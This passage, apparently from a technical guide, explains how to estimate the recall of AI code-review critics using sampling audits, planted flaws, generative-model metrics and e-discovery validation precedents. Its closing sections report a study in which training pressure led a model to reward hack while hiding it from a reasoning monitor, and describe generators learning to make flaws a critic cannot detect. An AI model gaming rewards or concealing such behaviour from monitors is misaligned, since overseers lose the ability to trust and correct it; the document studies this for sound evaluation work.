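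Distances are also less reliable when embeddings have many dimensions. The sentence embeddings that Sajjadi and colleagues used had 4,096. Sykes and colleagues proved an upper bound on the error of one method for estimating the whole curve, and this bound depends exponentially on the number of dimensions.

In *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity*, Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed (2023) placed real samples on the surface of a sphere and generated ones on a slightly smaller or larger sphere with the same center. The surfaces don't overlap, so precision and recall should both be low. But in high dimensions, precision approached 100% when the generated samples were on the smaller sphere and zero when they were on the larger one, while recall did the opposite. The researchers proved that this happens unless the number of samples grows exponentially with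 the number of dimensions.

The reason is easiest to see when the real samples lie on a sphere with a radius of 1. In high dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so two real samples are about √2, or 1.41, apart, and the balls around them have a radius of about 1.41. A generated sample at distance r from the center is about √(1 + r²) from each real sample, which is less than 1.41 whenever r is less than 1. A generated sample inside the sphere therefore counts as realistic, even at the center, but one just outside doesn't. If vague comments tend to have embeddings near the middle of the reference set, they could get high precision for the same reason.

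Coverage has the opposite bias from recall, so Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed propose using the lower of the two. This removed most of the asymmetry in their tests but did not solve the other problems.

### Sanity checks and the clipped metrics

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that all current metrics of this kind are flawed. They tested six pairs of metrics on simple artificial data for which they knew roughly what the scores should be. They left out curves like the one by Sajjadi and colleagues because they wanted metrics that give a single number. Each metric was scored pass or fail 30 times. Density did best among the precision-type metrics, with 18 passes, and no recall-type metric passed more than coverage's 13.

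The checks most relevant to critics are those where kinds of data go missing. The real data had ten clusters, and nine of them gradually disappeared from the generated data, one at a time in one version and all together in the other. Coverage and a metric called probabilistic recall were the only recall-type metrics that behaved correctly in both versions. This suggests they could detect when a critic stops reporting a kind of flaw, at least if the kinds form clearly separate clusters.

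Every metric failed when the two sets differed greatly in one dimension but were identical in many others. The metrics could fail in a similar way for a critic that never says anything is missing but whose comments resemble the reference flaws in subject, length and style. The scores also depended on dataset size, in many cases even at around 10,000 samples. Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of the metrics can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms. Evaluators could use them to argue that one critic covers more flaws than another, preferably with equal sample sizes, but not that a critic covers 80% of flaws.

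Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, tried to repair these problems. Their Clipped Coverage starts with this score for each real sample:

min(generated samples in its ball / k, 1)

With k = 5, a reference flaw with one comment in its ball gets 20% of the credit, whereas ordinary coverage gives it full credit. A critic that mentions a common kind of flaw only once would therefore get a lower score. Salvy and colleagues average the scores and adjust the result so it falls linearly as useless samples replace good ones. A score of 40% then means the generated set covers the real data as well as a set of 40% good and 60% useless samples would.

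Clipped Density limits the credit for each generated sample to 1 and the radius of each ball to the median radius. It also divides the result by the score that the real data would get. The limit on the radius can make a large difference. One image generator had a density of 247% on a collection of small photographs, mainly because of a few unusual ones, four of which each had more than 10,000 generated images in their balls. With the radius limited, the density fell to zero.

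The clipped metrics did better than the others in Salvy and colleagues' own tests, but Clipped Coverage failed 16 of the 30 checks in the benchmark by Räisä and colleagues. Salvy and colleagues dispute four of these failures. In two, the metric scored about 94% to 95% where the benchmark required at least 95%, and in the other two, they think the drop in score was correct. Without those four, Clipped Coverage would still have failed 12 checks, including the one with a difference in only one dimension.

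They also tested a rare missing class by adding a few pictures of trucks to the real set but none to the generated one. Clipped Coverage fell as the share of trucks rose to about 0.1%, so the metric does respond to rare classes, but the expected fall is only about 0.1 percentage points. In a separate test with 50,000 samples, the score's standard deviation from chance alone was just under one percentage point. A company that looked only at the overall score would probably not notice that its critic had stopped reporting a kind of flaw this rare.

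### Finding the kinds of flaw a critic has stopped reporting

It is more useful to look at where the two sets differ than at the overall score. Xu, Wei and Ma (2025), in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, calculate a ratio for each sample:

r = P/(½P + ½Q)

P is how common such samples are in the real set, and Q is how common they are in the generated set. The ratio is 1 if they are equally common, close to 0 if they occur almost only in the generated set, and close to 2 if they occur almost only in the real set. For the critic that makes 80% of its comments about logic errors, the ratio is 0.67 for logic errors, 1.2 for security holes, and 2 for missing features and data-loss bugs.

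A neural network can estimate the ratio from embeddings without labels. Xu and colleagues used this method on pictures of faces and data about gut bacteria to identify features the generators got wrong. Evaluators of a critic could read the reference flaws with ratios near 2 and look for something they have in common. This might reveal a kind of flaw that nobody thought to label, as long as the reference set contains examples of it.

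If people can label the kinds of flaws reliably, a table counting each kind is simpler and probably better than any of these metrics. Evaluators need enough comments to rule out chance as the reason a kind is missing. By the rule of three, that takes about 30 independent comments for a kind that makes up 10% of the reference set, such as data-loss bugs, and about 300 for a kind that makes up 1%.

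A kind of comment may also disappear because the programmers have stopped making that mistake or because the company is working on different code. To rule out these explanations after an update, the company can run the old and new versions of the critic on the same code changes and compare their confirmed finds. Suppose the old version finds ten data-loss bugs and the new version finds none of them. If a control rerun of the old version finds eight of the ten again, the update is a likely cause.

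The company can then test the new version on other known data-loss bugs. If the new version misses all 30 bugs in a representative sample, then by the rule of three its recall on that kind of flaw is at most about 10%, with 95% confidence.

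## A complete recall audit with numbers

In a full recall audit, auditors review samples of flagged and passed items without knowing which are which, as in e-discovery, and planted flaws measure the auditors' skill. Combining these methods to estimate a critic's flaw-level recall adapts them.

For the 10,000 code changes in the running example, the company could work in this order:

1. It writes down what makes a flaw serious, how to count related errors and what a comment must say to count as finding a flaw. It also divides serious flaws into grades, such as "critical" for those that would expose or destroy customer data.
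2. It chooses the operating point that developers will use and freezes the critic, including the model version, instructions, tools and computing budget.
3. It runs the critic on all 10,000 changes and saves the output. People check every reported flaw.
4. It draws one random sample from the 1,200 flagged changes and another from the 8,800 passed ones.
5. It adds some changes with planted flaws that the critic missed, then shuffles all the changes together.
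6. Auditors search each change for serious flaws. They see the code as it was before any fixes, without the critic's comments or verdict.
7. A second person tries to confirm each flaw the auditors report and grades its severity. Only then does someone check whether the critic had reported it.
8. The company calculates recall for each grade, with an interval.

If the company improved the critic's instructions halfway through the audit, the two halves would measure different critics. The company can save improvements for the next version.

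### Counting flaws in both samples

Suppose people confirm that the critic reported 700 real serious flaws, in 600 of the flagged changes. Auditors then check 200 flagged changes and 600 passed ones:

| | Flagged changes | Passed changes |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,200 | 8,800 |
| Audited | 200 | 600 |
| Unreported serious flaws in the sample | 30 | 7 (in 6 changes) |
| Changes that each audited change represents | 6 | 14.7 |
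| Estimated unreported flaws | 180 | 103 |

flaw-level recall = 700/(700 + 180 + 103) = 71%

All 30 unreported flaws in the flagged sample are in changes where the critic correctly reported a different flaw. Those changes already count as found, so item-level recall is still 600/688, or 87%.

Almost two-thirds of the unreported flaws are in flagged changes. If the company had audited only passed changes, it would have estimated flaw-level recall at 87% (700/803). This overestimate matters if developers fix only the flaws the critic names, because the 180 unreported flaws in flagged changes would stay in the code.

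The flagged sample also tests the item-level recall figure. The critic's report would be wrong for about 100 of the 200 sampled changes, and auditors found no serious flaws in those. By the rule of three, up to about 3% of the 600 wrongly flagged changes, or 18, could still contain a serious flaw. If 18 did, item-level recall would be 85%.

These figures assume that auditors find every flaw. Suppose they catch only 30 (60%) of 50 planted flaws that the critic missed. The estimated number of unreported flaws then rises from 283 to 471 (283/0.6), and flaw-level recall falls to 60% (700/1,171). An obvious flaw might distract auditors from a second one in the same change, so it makes sense to plant some of the 50 in flagged changes.

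### Calculating an interval

Flaws in the same change aren't independent, so the calculation should treat changes, not flaws, as the sampled units. The elusion interval for six flawed changes in 600 was 0.37% to 2.16%, or 32 to 190 flawed changes. At 7/6 flaws per flawed change, that is about 38 to 222 flaws. For the flagged sample, suppose 19 changes have one flaw, four have two and one has three, for a total of 30 flaws in 24 changes. The usual formula for a sample average then gives an interval of about 112 to 248 flaws.

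Adding the two lower ends and the two upper ends would make the combined interval too wide, because both samples are unlikely to be far off in the same direction. A standard approximation combines the distances from the best estimates instead:

lower end = 283 − √((180 − 112)² + (103 − 38)²) = 189

upper end = 283 + √((248 − 180)² + (222 − 103)²) = 420

With 189 unreported flaws, recall is 79%. With 420, it is 63%.

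The auditors' sensitivity is also uncertain. They caught 30 of 50 planted flaws, which gives a 95% interval of about 45% to 74%. Including this uncertainty in a similar way gives an interval for recall of about 48% to 70%, with a best estimate of 60%. A company could also use the bootstrap, in which a computer repeatedly redraws changes at random from each sample, with replacement, and recalculates recall. But with only six flawed changes in the passed sample, the bootstrap interval may be too narrow.

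The company should report each grade of severity separately. Suppose 60 of the 700 reported flaws are critical, and auditors find three unreported critical flaws in each sample. Before correcting for the auditors' misses, the results are:

| | Reported | Estimated unreported | Recall | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical flaws | 60 | 62 | 49% | 28–71% |
| Other serious flaws | 640 | 221 | 74% | 66–82% |
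| All serious flaws | 700 | 283 | 71% | 63–79% |

Recall may be much lower for critical flaws than the overall figure of 71%. The interval for critical flaws is very wide, but a company that relied on the 71% figure for them would be taking a considerable risk.

None of these intervals covers every source of error. People may have wrongly confirmed some of the 700 reported flaws, and other people might draw the line between serious and minor flaws differently. The company can recalculate recall under a stricter and a looser severity standard to see how much the result changes. It can't measure the effect of kinds of flaw that its auditors never recognize. If there were 200 more such flaws and the critic missed them all, recall would fall from 60% to 51%.

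### When the estimates disagree

Earlier calculations for the running example gave three estimates of item-level recall: 75% from planted flaws, 87% from sampling and 80% from overlap with a second critic.

The sampling estimate of recall is probably too high. It implies that the original critic missed 88 flawed changes, but people have already confirmed 96 that it missed and the second critic found. Presumably both critics missed others. Correcting for auditors who catch 60% of flawed changes raises the estimate to 147 misses and lowers recall to 80%, which agrees with the overlap estimate. The planted-flaw estimate has a 95% interval of about 68% to 81%, so chance could explain the remaining gap.

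A recall of 80% is therefore a reasonable conclusion, though shared blind spots could still make it too high.

Other patterns suggest different biases:

| Pattern | Likely explanations | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Planted-flaw recall is well above the sampling estimate | Planted flaws are easier than natural ones, or some kinds are missing | Compare the planted flaws with those the auditors found |
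| Planted-flaw recall is well below it | Planted flaws are harder, or auditors overlook the same flaws as the critic | Measure auditors on planted flaws that the critic missed |
| The overlap estimate is well above it | The critics share blind spots | Count the auditors' finds that both critics missed |
| The overlap estimate is well below it | The critics specialize, people overlooked matches, or auditors missed flaws | Run the second critic on the audited changes and check its finds |

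Averaging the estimates is a bad idea because their biases often point in the same direction. It is usually better to start with the estimate from the random sample, which contains natural flaws, and correct it. Estimates that all agree can still be wrong if every critic and auditor misses the same kind of flaw.

### How e-discovery protocols divide the work

An influential model is *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig.* (2018), an order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois on how to search for documents in an antitrust case. Once a party using technology-assisted review (TAR) believes it has found substantially all the relevant documents, it must draw three random samples: 500 documents that the review identified as relevant, 500 that human reviewers rejected and 2,000 that the software excluded.

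An attorney who knows the case then judges all 3,000 documents without knowing which group each came from or how anyone had classified it. The attorney may have worked on the original review, so the check is blind but not necessarily independent.

The opposing side receives a table of the attorney's decisions, the recall calculation and a copy of each relevant, non-privileged document in the sample that the review missed. The two sides then discuss whether the review is substantially complete. If they can't agree, a court-appointed special master decides, and either side can ask the court to review the decision. If the samples suggest that many important documents remain, the reviewing party must continue its review and may have to repeat the validation.

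ACEDS reports that the courts in the Uber and insulin cases later adopted this design. Ahmadia and colleagues note that an order in the Uber case also required disclosure of recall and prevalence but did not specify a percentage for either.

Under the chicken order, an estimated recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but the number alone doesn't determine whether the review is adequate. This range isn't a sensible target for AI critics because, as Grossman and Cormack explain, it reflects how often competent reviewers agree about relevance. Each reviewer typically selects only about 70% of the documents that another considers relevant.

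They also suggest a more convincing test, which nobody had used when they wrote in 2020. A second team would review the same sample as a control, so that people could compare its recall with the original review's. A company could adapt this by having ordinary code reviewers check the audited changes. If the reviewers found 55% of the flaws and the critic found 71%, the critic would be better at finding flaws than ordinary review, even though it missed 29% of them.

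Under the order, the opposing side doesn't automatically receive the sampled documents that the attorney judged irrelevant, so it can't easily tell whether the attorney overlooked something. An outside evaluator of an AI company's critic would have the same problem if the company shared only the flaws its auditors found, so the evaluator should also ask for some of the changes that the auditors considered sound.

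### The airline case

Disclosure can reveal errors in reported figures. In *In re Domestic Airline Travel Antitrust Litigation*, United Airlines used TAR to choose documents to hand over to the plaintiffs. It agreed to aim for an estimated recall of at least 75% and to test the result on a validation sample. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2018) describes two conflicting sets of results:

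| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Control set, as United first reported it | 85% | 58% |
| Validation sample, as the plaintiffs calculated it | 97.4% | 16.7% |

The two sides discussed the discrepancy from May until late July 2018. United then said that it had misreported the control-set figures and that the correct ones were consistent with the validation sample.

So United's recall was apparently higher than it first reported. The serious error was in precision. A precision of 58% would have meant that about two million of the 3.5 million documents were relevant, but only about 600,000 were. The plaintiffs already had 70 attorneys reviewing documents, and the court granted their request for a six-month extension.

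The plaintiffs could spot the discrepancy because their agreement with United entitled them to the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives in the validation sample. Companies that report a critic's recall should publish the same counts so that others can check the arithmetic.

United also argued that the plaintiffs had always stressed high recall and "got what they bargained for". The court replied that the agreement also mentioned a reasonable level of precision. If a critic had a precision of 17%, people would check about six reports for each real flaw. A company that sets a recall target should therefore set a minimum precision too.

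### When an estimate expires

A recall estimate applies to one critic at one operating point on one source of work. It can become outdated when any of these changes.

If only the critic changes, the company can reuse the audited changes, as long as nobody has used them to improve the new version. The 200 flagged changes in the example would contain about 117 flaws that the old critic reported and 30 that it didn't, and the 600 passed changes contain seven. Suppose the new version finds 110, 15 and 3 of these, respectively. Using the same weights as before, its recall is:

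(125 × 6 + 3 × 14.7)/(147 × 6 + 7 × 14.7) = 81%

People also have to check any new flaws it reports and add the real ones to the list.

A new generator (the model that writes the code) requires a new sample, because it may make different mistakes. OpenAI's Codex reviewer had higher recall on human-written code than on code by Codex, so an estimate from one doesn't apply to the other. The company could also keep auditing a small sample of passed changes. If it audited 50 a month, auditors would find about one flawed change every two months if elusion were 1%, and two or three a month if it rose to 5%. This would reveal a large shift in elusion within a few months, but not a small one.

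#### Training against the critic

The old estimate can be especially misleading if developers use the critic to train the generator. Suppose a generator makes 10,000 code changes, 1,000 of which contain one serious flaw each. The critic reports 700 of the flaws and raises no false alarms. Training then removes 90% of the flaws that the critic can detect and none of the others:

| | Before training | After training |
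|---|---|---|
| Flaws the critic reports | 700 | 70 |
| Flaws it misses | 300 | 300 |
| Recall | 70% | 19% |
| Elusion | 3.2% | 3.0% |

The code now has 370 flaws instead of 1,000. But a change that passes review is about as likely to be flawed as before, and the critic can't detect most of the remaining flaws. If the company still assumed a recall of 70%, it would estimate a total of 100 flaws.

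The generator might also learn to make flaws that are harder for the critic to detect. If training added another 100 of these, recall would be 15% and elusion would rise to 4%.

Trębacz and colleagues watch for this at OpenAI, where the same underlying model writes and reviews code. They know of no clean way to measure it, so they compare how often the reviewer finds actionable issues in code written by Codex and by people. Authors changed their code after 46% of comments on changes made entirely by Codex and 53% of comments on human-written changes. The team concluded that the reviewer was similarly effective on both. This is weak evidence about recall, because missed flaws don't produce comments.

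Google has published an example of training that made bad behavior harder to see. Its researchers analyzed a small, non-production training run in which a penalty affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. They looked for reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts to score well without doing the task properly. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

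A monitor that relied on mentions of hacking in the model's reasoning could have caught at most 89% of the hacks at the start of training and 64% at the end. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the rate of these mentions stayed about the same, so the penalty is a likely cause of the drop. The experiment examined a model's reasoning, not flaws in finished code, so a code critic might not lose as much recall.

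Training against a monitor can sometimes help. *CoT Monitoring* describes experiments in which adding a monitor of a model's reasoning to the training reward could produce more capable and better-aligned agents when the training pressure was light. Developers may reasonably accept some loss of recall in exchange for fewer flaws.

Google's researchers could see the problem because they looked for signs of hacking in the solutions as well as in the reasoning. Developers who train a generator against a critic similarly need evidence that doesn't depend on that critic. They can check the generator's work with a second critic that isn't used in training, but it may miss the same flaws as the first, so they should also have people audit a new random sample of the work that passed.
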